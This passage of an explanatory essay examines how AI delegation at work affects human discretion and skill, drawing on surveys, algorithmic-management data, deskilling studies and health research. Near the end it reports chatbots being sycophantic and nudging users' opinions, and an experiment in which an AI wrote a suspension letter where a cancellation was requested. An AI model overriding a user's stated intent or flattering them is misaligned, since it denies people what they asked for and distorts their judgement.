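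Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Some written answers fit this well, such as one from a respondent who wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". But only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve, choose or override, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result. Many of the other respondents may have taken their final say for granted, as people do when they hire a travel agent. The question was how they would like the AI to perform the task, and it didn't mention who should decide. It went only to people who wanted at least some AI involvement.

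Respondents were willing to pay a median of $10 for a one-off service to take over a task, although 28.8% of the answers were $0. This is consistent with the experiments in which people paid to keep control. Most of the work in booking a flight is searching and filling in forms, and a person can pay to avoid that and still choose where to go. The question about "how much of the task" doesn't distinguish the work from the choice.

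### The Human Agency Scale

A larger survey from Stanford University, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), tried to measure human involvement directly. It asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that they did in their own jobs. Workers rated on a five-point scale how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do all of it. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of the tasks, even after the researchers had asked workers to think about losing their jobs and about how much they enjoyed the work. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

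The study also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

- H1: the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: the agent and the human are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

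H3 was the dominant choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). The researchers also had 52 AI experts rate the tasks. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues read this as workers preferring more human agency, and warn of friction as AI improves.

The question's wording doesn't support that reading very well. It asked "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to do the task effectively, which is about what the task requires, as the definitions of the five levels mostly are too. The assessor could truthfully answer that the insurer's system needs no collaboration, because it settles claims without her, and still badly want to decide them herself. A colleague who hated paperwork might answer that the AI needs constant help, because he expects it to make mistakes, and be delighted if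 it stopped needing any.

Some evidence suggests that the question measures something other than a wish to keep the work. Wheeler and colleagues asked nearly the same question, and people's answers did not predict how much automation they wanted once the analysis accounted for trust and the other factors. So the gap between workers and experts may largely be a disagreement about how good AI was in early 2025, when the Stanford team collected its data. If so, the gap could close as workers see better systems, even if they value control as much as before.

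The spoken interviews in the Stanford study give more direct evidence. When describing how they imagined using AI, 28.0% of workers expressed fear, concern or other negative feelings. Of these, 45.0% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23.0% feared losing their jobs and 16.3% mentioned AI's lack of human qualities. This last group, less than 5% of all the workers, included people who wanted to keep their creative control or their agency in making decisions. Few workers therefore raised control unprompted, though an open question about using AI in daily work gives them little reason to. Feelings also varied by field, and workers in arts, design and media were positive about automating only 17.1% of the tasks.

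### Jobs and autonomy compared

Two surveys by Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, allow a rough comparison between fear for jobs and fear of losing control. For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. After asking about their hopes, it asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and an answer could fall into several.

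Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and autonomy and agency at 21.9%. A decline in people's thinking skills worried 16.3%.

The near tie between jobs and autonomy depends on how the categories are defined. "Autonomy and agency" included AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and employers or others forcing people to use AI. These concern control at different levels, from a single job to society as a whole. Governance, surveillance, loss of meaning and the fear of weakening skills each had a separate category. Merging a few of these with autonomy could put control well ahead of jobs, while splitting autonomy into its parts could put it far behind. The gap of 0.4 percentage points is too small to establish which ranks higher, especially since an AI system did the sorting.

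Concern about jobs was also the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall, which Anthropic takes as a sign that this issue was more salient than any other. That is plausible, but a concern can be important to people without predicting their overall view of AI. If enthusiasts and sceptics worry about autonomy equally, that worry won't predict who is which, however deep it is. The findings are also limited because the participants all used Claude and had presumably found it worth using, and because an interview that starts with hopes may put people in a hopeful mood.

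The second survey also included people who don't use AI. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov survey 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. Of the 20 possible harms listed, respondents worried most often about job loss (64%), and 56% worried about cognitive dependency, in which relying on AI leaves people unable to think for themselves. These percentages are much higher than in the interviews mainly because people select more worries from a list than they think of unprompted, and because anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" counted.

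Worry about dependency was mostly about the future. When asked how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow, only about a fifth of survey respondents who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. The people who relied on AI most were thus often the least concerned. Similarly, 46% of Americans who used AI at work every day worried about dependency, compared with 62% of those who never used it at work.

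Experience with AI may reassure people, or worried people may avoid it. People may also stop noticing dependency once they have it, in which case their lack of worry would be poor evidence that they aren't dependent. Answers to the question about disruption don't show which explanation is right, since a person can find a tool very useful without having lost the ability to think. In the interviews, about half of those who mentioned skills wasting away had seen it happen, and teachers were especially likely to report it. Tests of people's skills are better evidence of skill loss than how much people worry about it.

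The YouGov survey also asked about power over AI itself, which is closer to collective control. Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts, and 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating it. Most people therefore want someone other than the companies to have a say, but it is less clear that they want a say themselves, since trusting experts is also a way of delegating. The evidence on personal control is more direct. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Wheeler and colleagues, most Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

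### Fears and choices

When people face a concrete choice, they often hand over decisions more readily than their stated fears suggest. Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms if they benefit from them* reports on experiments by Gabi Schaap and colleagues in which people's objections to algorithms fell away when they could see what they stood to gain. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf varied how much money people would get for letting an algorithm decide. Under some of the payment terms, telling people how accurate the algorithm was made them more willing to rely on it, as one would expect if they had kept control partly because they doubted it.

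Not all the evidence suggests that people want to delegate. In the YouGov survey, nearly half of respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on the tasks where they rated AI most capable, such as research and data analysis. In Wheeler's survey, only 16.0% of answers were "none", but its respondents had all used AI, answered some months later, and were mostly considering tasks outside their jobs. A person may gladly let an agent plan her holiday but refuse to use one in her paid work, perhaps to protect her income, her discretion or both.

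People can also like getting advice from an AI without giving it any control. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money.

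People's choices and fears often concern different things, so the choices don't show that the fears are insincere. A person who lets an agent answer her landlord's email gives up very little, and her choice shows how much she values control over that email. Her fear may be about a society in which software answers everyone's emails, sets their rents and handles their complaints. As with citizens selling their votes, her own choice has almost no effect on whether that happens, so she can reasonably delegate the email and still dread such a society.

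Choices also reveal how much people value control only when people can choose whether to give it up. Every principal in the experiments started with the decision right and could name her terms for giving it up. Some workers make a similar choice when they accept lower pay for a job with more discretion. The assessor had no chance to set terms for giving up control.

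## Who decides how work is done

The assessor had no chance to set terms because employers usually have the right to decide how to organise work. Workers have discretion only where their employer leaves a decision open, on purpose or because it can't see what they are doing. Automation can reduce or increase that discretion.

### Two ways to automate the same job

An insurer would probably move from skilled assessors to a button in stages. It might first split each claim into tasks, such as checking the policy, estimating the damage, looking for fraud and writing the letter. The company can then record when each task starts and finishes and what the result is. Next, software sends each task to whoever is free. The assessor who prices a burned kitchen no longer chooses which case to take first or hears the claimant explain how the fire started.

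The company can then set the pace. If an estimate takes six minutes on average, a new one can appear on her screen every six minutes, and phoning a claimant because something looks odd will put her behind. Finally, the company scores her work, perhaps by counting estimates within 5% of the software's figure as correct. She can still disagree with the software, but differing by more than 5% lowers her score even when she is right.

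The insurer could instead have automated the parts of the job that needed no judgement. If the assessor used to spend half her day copying policy numbers and writing standard letters, she would now have the whole day for disputed claims and could go to see the kitchen herself.

Automation can benefit some workers while reducing others' control over their work in the same workplace. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) summarizes a case study of a hospital pharmacy that installed a drug-dispensing robot. The pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients. The assistants, who used to pick medicines from the shelves, now loaded the robot and put each item where it directed them. The technicians had once done much the same work as the assistants, but they gained skill and status because the robot often broke down and only they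 had permission to fix it. Assistants couldn't make repairs even if they knew how. The difference between the technicians' and assistants' jobs therefore came largely from a hospital rule, which the hospital could have written differently.

It matters both which tasks machines take over and who gets authority over the rest. Employers gain most from removing workers' discretion when output is easy to measure and workers leave too often to be worth training. Employers lose from removing it when cases vary in ways that nobody has written down.

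### Braverman's deskilling thesis

Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers mostly have an incentive to take control of how work is done. An employer buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work, and then has to get as much work as possible out of that time. This is hard if the workers understand the job better than the manager, because they can decide among themselves what a reasonable pace is. Managers therefore gather the workers' knowledge, plan the work themselves and leave the workers to follow instructions. Braverman called this separating conception from execution. Splitting up a skilled job also saves money, because the employer has to pay a skilled wage only for the skilled part.

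One of his examples was the programmed machine tool. Machinists could have learned to write the programs, but managers usually gave that work to office staff. Deskilling in this sense means that a job requires less skill, though the person doing it may be as skilled as ever.

The main objection is that Braverman described only one management strategy and said little about how workers affect it. Workers resist, and managers often need their goodwill. The economist Andrew Friedman argued in 1977 that many firms prefer "responsible autonomy", giving workers leeway so that they will cooperate and handle unforeseen problems. Braverman's defenders reply that he was describing a tendency that firms follow when they can. That makes the thesis hard to test, because any firm that leaves its workers alone may simply have been unable to control them.

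Recent evidence supports the critics' claim that employers use a variety of strategies. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study of generative AI at more than 20 companies, found wide variation in how firms used the technology and no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. But Friedman's argument offers workers limited reassurance, because under responsible autonomy they have discretion only as long as it is profitable for the employer. One reason it is profitable is that workers can handle situations that the rules don't cover. If AI agents learn to handle those situations too, employers will have less reason to give workers discretion.

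### Robots and autonomy in Europe

Nikolova and colleagues also tested the effect of robots by combining surveys of European workers from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with counts of industrial robots across 14 industries and 20 countries. They measured autonomy by whether workers can choose the order, method and speed of their tasks, which closely matches job discretion.

A simple comparison of robot adoption and workers' feelings could mislead, because a boom in one country's car industry, for example, might affect both. The researchers therefore predicted each industry's robot adoption from the same industry's adoption in other countries, and used only the predicted adoption in the comparison. This doesn't remove the effect of events that affect an industry in every country at once.

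They found that doubling robotisation, measured as the number of robots added per 10,000 workers over four years, reduced autonomy by about 1%. The autonomy index has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so this is a very small effect, about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

Nikolova and colleagues argue that the effect accumulates. They calculate that autonomy would fall by 7.5% if the food industry, which has 74 robots per 10,000 workers, caught up with the car industry, which has 629. They get this figure by multiplying 1% by the 7.5-fold increase, but their model uses a roughly logarithmic scale, on which each doubling has about the same effect. Going from 74 to 629 takes about three doublings, so the loss would be nearer 3%. The example also compares total numbers of robots, while the model uses the number added.

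The average loss came entirely from people with repetitive tasks and disappeared among those who worked with computers. The researchers interpret working with a computer as being in control of the machine. That can't be right in general, because the assessor works with a computer all day without controlling it. The data also don't show who worked alongside a robot, so many of the respondents who used computers may just have had office jobs far from one.

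In the 2021 survey, the effect on autonomy was positive. Workers may have adapted, but that survey also included far more graduates (54% of the sample, up from about 30% before) and took place during the pandemic. The study is decent evidence that robots have slightly reduced the discretion of people in routine jobs, though its evidence about other workers is weak.

### Algorithmic management

Industrial robots mostly do manual work, while algorithmic management software does part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, tracking speed or rating performance. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) and summarises the results in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* The table gives the share of managers whose firms had at least one tool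 of each kind.

| Kind of tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

These figures show how common the tools are, but not how much they restrict workers. The definition is broad and doesn't require AI, so it covers both a shop that uses software to draw up its rota and a warehouse that times every movement. The number of tools that US firms use is more informative. Over three-quarters of managers there said that their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools on the OECD's list, which includes monitoring the tone of calls and emails.

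About 60% of managers said that the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. Some of that autonomy may have come from the workers they manage, but the survey didn't include workers. Nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools also had at least one concern. The most common were that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%) and that they couldn't follow the software's logic (27%). Workers will find it hard to contest a target that their own manager can't explain.

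### Supervising AI

Armstrong and Shah found that where companies used generative AI, workers did less of the work themselves and spent more time overseeing it. Some customer service staff now watch a chatbot talk to customers. An insurer that the study calls Epsilon wants its field agents, who judge the risk of insuring a property, to review software-prepared assessments instead of searching through manuals.

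Supervising a machine can be a good job or a bad one. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace have interesting, well-paid work, while people who mind machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. The quality of the job depends largely on whether the supervisor can choose what to hand over to the machine, set the aim and reject the result.

In many of the companies, employees could do all of this. They used a chatbot when it helped and ignored it when they didn't trust it. An engineering director called Mark used it for the software tests he dreaded and for a part of app-building that wasn't his speciality. Employees gained discretion this way, but they may not keep it. Companies found it hard to measure the returns from tools that everyone used differently, and after about a year of experiments their finance departments wanted to see those returns. Requiring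 everyone to use the same tool in the same way would make them easier to measure.

People's control over their work also depends on how much time they have for each decision. An assessor who handles ten claims in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each. If AI agents process the claims and she supervises a hundred claims a day, she has less than five minutes for each. She is responsible for ten times as many decisions but can influence each one much less. The agents could pass her only the ten most unusual claims, which would give her 48 minutes for each again, but then the software, or whoever set its threshold, would decide which claims get human judgement.

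Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, says that a person supervising AI may have too much to check or so little to do that their attention fades, and can face both problems in a single day. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues think that repeated requests to approve an agent's actions may also make people less attentive, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). The supervisor may still take the blame. In PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, a researcher says that when an agent does something wrong, the person who owns it will be held responsible.

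Supervising agents therefore probably increases discretion for people who assign the agents tasks and reduces it for people who receive the agents' output in a queue. The MIT study doesn't establish which group is larger. Its interviews took place between 2023 and 2025, often with managers instead of the affected workers, and companies began discussing agents only near the end of that period.

### What workers would give up for discretion

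The laboratory studies measured control premiums for single decisions, while *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (Maestas, Mullen and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much the conditions of a whole job are worth in pay. The researchers gave 1,815 American workers ten choices between two imaginary jobs, usually modelled on the worker's own. The jobs in each pair differed in pay and in two other features chosen at random, such as the pace of work or the freedom to choose how to do it.

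From these choices they estimated how much each feature (*b*) and the logarithm of pay (*d*) added to a job's appeal. The share of pay that a worker would give up for the feature is then

share of pay = 1 − e^(−*b*/*d*)

The University of Oregon's *Study finds job perks may be worth more than a raise* puts the value of setting one's own schedule at 8.9% of wages, compared with 16.4% for ten days of paid leave. At the sample's average wage of $29.92 an hour, this control would be worth about $2.66 an hour.

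Maestas and colleagues' formula implies that workers would take a 56% pay cut to move from the worst job to the best on all nine kinds of working condition. They call this equivalent to a 56% raise, but someone who would take that cut would need a 127% raise to go back to the worst job. Discretion over methods is only one part of this total, and the total is an extrapolation, because the imaginary jobs all paid within 25% of the worker's current wage.

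Averages also hide large differences in what workers value. Maestas and colleagues cite an experiment with applicants for call-centre jobs in which most put no value on a flexible schedule and a minority valued it highly. If every employer in a trade installs the same software, the workers who lose most are those who would have given up the most pay to keep their discretion.

### Job control and health

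Low control at work may also damage health. The best-known evidence comes from Whitehall II, a study that enrolled 10,308 British civil servants in the 1980s. Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues reported in 1997 that people with low job control on two occasions, about three years apart, had nearly twice the odds of developing coronary heart disease as those with high control both times. The difference remained after they adjusted for employment grade and standard risk factors such as smoking.

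Confounding makes it hard to tell whether low control at work causes heart disease. People with little control at work also tend to have less money and to have had poorer childhoods, either of which could harm their hearts. A civil servant's grade captures only some of these differences. Illness could also come first, if people who are already unwell end up in jobs with less control.

*Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, a much larger Danish study, followed 1.66 million employees for about ten years. People with job strain, which combines high demands with low control, had a 16% higher rate of heart disease, but adjusting for household income reduced the difference to 10%. Before any adjustment, people with job strain had 2.6 more cases a year per 10,000 people. *Psychosocial job conditions and biomarkers of cardiovascular disease* cites a larger figure,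 34%, from a pooled analysis of 46 cohorts, but notes that experimental studies are lacking.

A modest effect on the heart seems plausible, but these studies can't separate the effects of low control from those of heavy demands. The distinction matters for automation because an assessor who presses a button at her own pace has low control but not job strain. If a new file arrives every six minutes, she may well have both.

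### Legal limits and workers' votes

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who get their work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* explains that the directive requires platforms to be open about how their algorithms manage people, and requires humans to make or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions. The directive also presumes that a platform which controls someone's work is their employer unless the platform proves otherwise. These rules would help the driver whose account software can close without a reason, because a person would have to answer his appeal, but they would give him little more say over his routes or pace.

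EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and several were running late. Germany was still drafting its law in May and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platforms, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) described progress across the EU as slow in August and expected the main Czech provisions to apply from January 2027. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until it is written into national law, so there has been no time to measure its effects. The directive wouldn't cover the assessor, who is an ordinary employee, but Europe is actively debating wider rules on algorithmic management, according to the OECD.

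Codetermination gives ordinary employees a formal part in running a company. Besides the seats on supervisory boards that Ober and Tasioulas mention, German law provides for works councils that employees elect. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors staff, and if they can't agree, an arbitration panel decides. A council at the insurer could therefore refuse to let the company penalize assessors for disagreeing with the software. It would have much less power over whether software should settle claims at all.

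There is little direct evidence that such rights protect discretion. In the OECD survey, Germany had the lowest use of monitoring tools among the four European countries, but its 64% was not far below France's 71%. Among firms without algorithmic management, staff resistance was the second most common reason for not using it in Europe and Japan, after cost. In the United States, the second most common reason was a lack of skills. Almost two-thirds of firms using the tools said they consulted workers or their representatives, but the OECD says researchers still need to measure whether such safeguards work.

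Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed research on codetermination in general in 2022 and found that it had either no effect or only small positive effects on workers and firms. One of their explanations is that existing laws give workers little real authority. If so, we can learn little from these results about what would happen if workers could veto the automation of their own decisions.

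## How delegated decisions and lost skills weaken a person's say

A worker who can veto a machine's decisions still has to know when to use the veto. Suppose the insurer's works council wins the claims assessor the right to reject any settlement the software proposes, and she is then assigned the kitchen fire claim. An AI agent has already read the policy, collected photographs and repair quotes, and checked the family's past claims. It lists three outcomes in order: repair the kitchen for $11,000, replace it for $18,000, or refuse the claim because the wiring was old. It has already ticked the first. She reads the summary, finds nothing wrong and approves the repair.

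Officially the decision is hers, because she could have decided otherwise, but every step before her click narrowed her choice. If the agent left out a photograph of smoke damage in the bedroom above, she can't take the damage into account. The list draws her attention away from a fourth outcome, such as paying for a temporary kitchen while an electrician investigates. Approving takes one click, whereas changing the amount requires a written justification. After three years of approving, she may no longer remember what a kitchen costs, and would then struggle to say what is wrong with an estimate even if she suspected it was bad.

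### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A boss who signs whatever her deputy puts in front of her has formal authority, while the deputy has real authority.

In their model, the person with the right to decide finds out which option is best for her with probability *E*, and her adviser finds out which option he prefers with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her own best option. If only the adviser is informed, she follows his recommendation, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing or choosing blindly. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The adviser's choice therefore prevails with probability

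(1 − *E*) × *e*

Now put an AI system in the adviser's place and suppose that it is informed 90% of the time.

| | She is informed 80% of the time | She is informed 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| She decides | 80% | 20% |
| The AI's recommendation decides | 18% | 72% |
| Neither is informed | 2% | 8% |

Only her own knowledge differs between the two columns; her formal authority and the quality of the AI are the same. The AI's share is at most 1 − *E*, so if she is informed 80% of the time, even a flawless system would decide only a fifth of the claims.

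Her knowledge could fall this far without any carelessness on her part. Finding out takes effort, and the effort pays less when the adviser is good. Let *α* be the value to her of the adviser's favourite option, as a fraction of the value of her own. If she stays uninformed she can expect *αe*, so informing herself gains her only 1 − *αe*. Suppose also that the cost of her effort rises with the square of *E*, and that being certain would cost half of what her ideal decision is worth. Her best choice is then

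*E* = 1 − *αe*

She would choose to be informed 80% of the time with a mediocre system (*e* = 0.4, *α* = 0.5), but only 19% of the time with a good one whose aims nearly match hers (*e* = *α* = 0.9). The good system would leave her better off, raising the average value of a decision, minus her effort, from 0.52 to 0.83 of the value of an ideal decision. But the AI would decide 73% of the claims instead of 8%.

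Losing skill makes this harder to reverse. Suppose that years of approving have doubled the effort she needs to work out a claim for herself, which halves her best *E*. While the AI stays good, this hardly hurts her. Then the insurer adjusts the software to pay out less, and *α* drops to 0.5. With her old skill, she would respond by informing herself about 55% of the claims. Without it, she would manage only about 28%, assuming she noticed the adjustment, and the software would decide 65% of all claims.

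The model makes other assumptions that fit AI poorly. It assumes that the two parties' knowledge is independent, but the assessor learns about the fire mostly from the agent's file, so if the agent misses something, she probably will too. It also assumes that an uninformed adviser stays silent, but a chatbot usually answers even when it doesn't have a good answer. If the AI always recommends something and she follows it whenever she is uninformed, its share in the second column rises from 72% to 80%. Finally, the model assumes that an informed person acts on what she knows.

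### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In aviation and similar work, people have missed problems that a system failed to flag and have followed its advice when it was wrong.

In one randomised experiment in their review, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI favourably. Researchers can assign effort at random but not attitudes, so the finding about effort is firmer. It suggests that having to write the justification would by itself lead the assessor to approve more bad settlements.

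Training may not prevent overreliance on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that doctors who had been taught how AI works and fails still followed a model's wrong advice. People reading scans also became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Sánchez treats these results as preliminary because they come from single studies or simulated readings.

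Doctors can also make too little use of AI. In a randomised trial of diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had it either asked it poor questions or gave its answers too little weight. The trial used written cases and a model from 2023, but the result is a reason not to assume that people defer to a machine whenever it outperforms them.

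### Losing the skill to disagree

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which these systems raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

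In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported how doctors in Poland performed without AI once they were used to having it. Across 1,443 unaided procedures by 19 doctors, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a drop of about 6%, but it is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes between the two periods, such as in the mix of patients or how busy the clinics were, could explain some of the fall. A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least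 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures in the three periods, and inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the start.

The margins of error are just narrow enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, though the two studies counted different things. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so this study can't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of time either. It is still unclear whether AI erodes experts' existing skills.

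The evidence that AI can stop people from gaining a skill in the first place is stronger, because it comes from randomised trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on debugging (finding out why code fails), a skill programmers need to catch an AI's mistakes. The group with AI was not significantly faster at the tasks.

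The researchers also watched recordings of every session and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What the developer did | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
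| Had the AI do everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began alone and handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

The trial assigned the assistant at random, so it supports the claim that having it lowered scores on this quiz. It doesn't show that asking good questions protects learning, because the developers chose how to use the assistant, and the curious ones might have learned more anyway. About 26 people were divided among six patterns of use, so some of these averages are based on only a few people. The developers also took the quiz right after the tasks, so it can't show how long the gap lasts.

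In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) ranks studies of AI's effects on skill by how well their designs support causal claims. One of the strongest is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised students' scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. Another group, whose version gave hints instead of solutions, scored 127% higher in practice, with no detectable loss on the exam. In a different trial, access to an AI assistant raised people's unaided test scores. Fan concludes that the effect seems to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but that no study has yet tested this directly, and that the evidence doesn't support a claim that AI raises or lowers skill across whole populations.

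Studies in which people chose how much AI to use give weaker support. In the logic-puzzle experiment described in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, but this may be because weaker solvers asked more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers. Signs of reliance on AI were generally associated with slower improvement, but not among programmers on the rosters of two elite contests.

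People may also remember less of their own work when they use AI to do it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 41% of students who wrote a program with AI couldn't recall a single line of it two days later, compared with 4% of those who wrote one without AI. If the same happens to the assessor, she will find it hard to answer for her decisions when a claimant rings.

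### When delegation respects autonomy

Losing a skill doesn't always weaken a person's say. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They still choose where to go. The loss matters when people needed the skill to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on that judgement.

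The philosophers' accounts of autonomy suggest that a person can hand over a decision and still run her own life if she meets three conditions. She should endorse the arrangement, as Frankfurt's theory requires. She should understand it well enough for her endorsement to count, which means knowing roughly what the system does, how often it fails and whose aims it serves. And she should be able to revoke it, because on Wall's view autonomy means continuing to make one's own decisions. The assessor probably meets all three when she lets an agent plan her holiday. At work, the insurer handed over her decisions without needing her endorsement.

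Revocability is the easiest of these to lose without noticing, because a person can keep the legal right to take a decision back while losing the skill, records or colleagues she would need to make it herself.

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people could lose their autonomy even to an AI that always acted in their interests. He compares this to conservatorship, in which a court hands control of someone's affairs to a guardian. From 2008 to 2021, Britney Spears's father controlled the singer's money, work and daily schedule while she performed on world tours. Even a guardian who made every choice well would have left her unable to run her own life.

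The comparison with Spears fits an AI that people can't switch off, but it fits ordinary delegation poorly, because she couldn't end the arrangement when she wanted to. Krook replies that the freedom to stop delegating may not be worth much. If the machine's choices are reliably better, people who decide for themselves get worse results, and institutions will come to resist human decisions. He imagines a self-driving car that won't drive its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. Worse results alone don't take away anyone's autonomy, since most choices have drawbacks. His point about institutions is more serious, because the right to drive would mean little if no insurer would cover people who drive themselves.

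One objection is that people have always relied on doctors and lawyers. A patient who signs a consent form has formal authority over her operation, while the surgeon usually has the real authority, and hardly anyone thinks this ruins the patient's autonomy. Sharma and colleagues accept the comparison and argue that a doctor could disempower patients, because she controls their access to drugs and much of what they know about their own health. That is partly why medicine has ethical training and a principle of patient autonomy. A patient can also get a second opinion, whereas asking the same AI model twice doesn't produce an independent one. But these differences come from institutions, and lawmakers could write similar duties for AI companies.

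The objection is weaker when the person relying on the machine is the expert. Patients don't need to know how to find an adenoma, because their doctors do. If the doctors can no longer find one unaided, the patients are trusting a system that neither they nor their doctors can check. The family with the burned kitchen relies on the assessor in the same way. They may never find out that $11,000 was too little, whereas a sailor whose GPS fails will probably notice that the harbour isn't where it should be.

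### Reliance and manipulation

Relying on someone means using their judgement in place of one's own. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. A patient can rely heavily on an honest doctor without being manipulated, and a shopper who distrusts every advertisement may still fall for a fake countdown clock. The remedies also differ. Someone who relies too much on an honest system needs practice and a way to stop relying on it, while someone who is being manipulated needs the system to stop deceiving them.

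AI can distort a person's judgement without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot that favoured one side of an issue. The participants' texts moved towards that side, and so did their own opinions. Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, giving answers that match what the user seems to believe.

In a third kind of case, the AI changes what a person does without changing her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 participants. Some of them wanted a cancellation letter, but the AI drew on the earlier conversation and wrote a suspension letter instead. Of the people given the switched letter, 75.0% sent it. Some of them may have come to prefer suspension, so this figure exaggerates the loss of control. But 11 of the people who sent it said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. An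 open refusal at least lets people know that they haven't got their way. When the AI openly resisted the request, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent did what they had asked for.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

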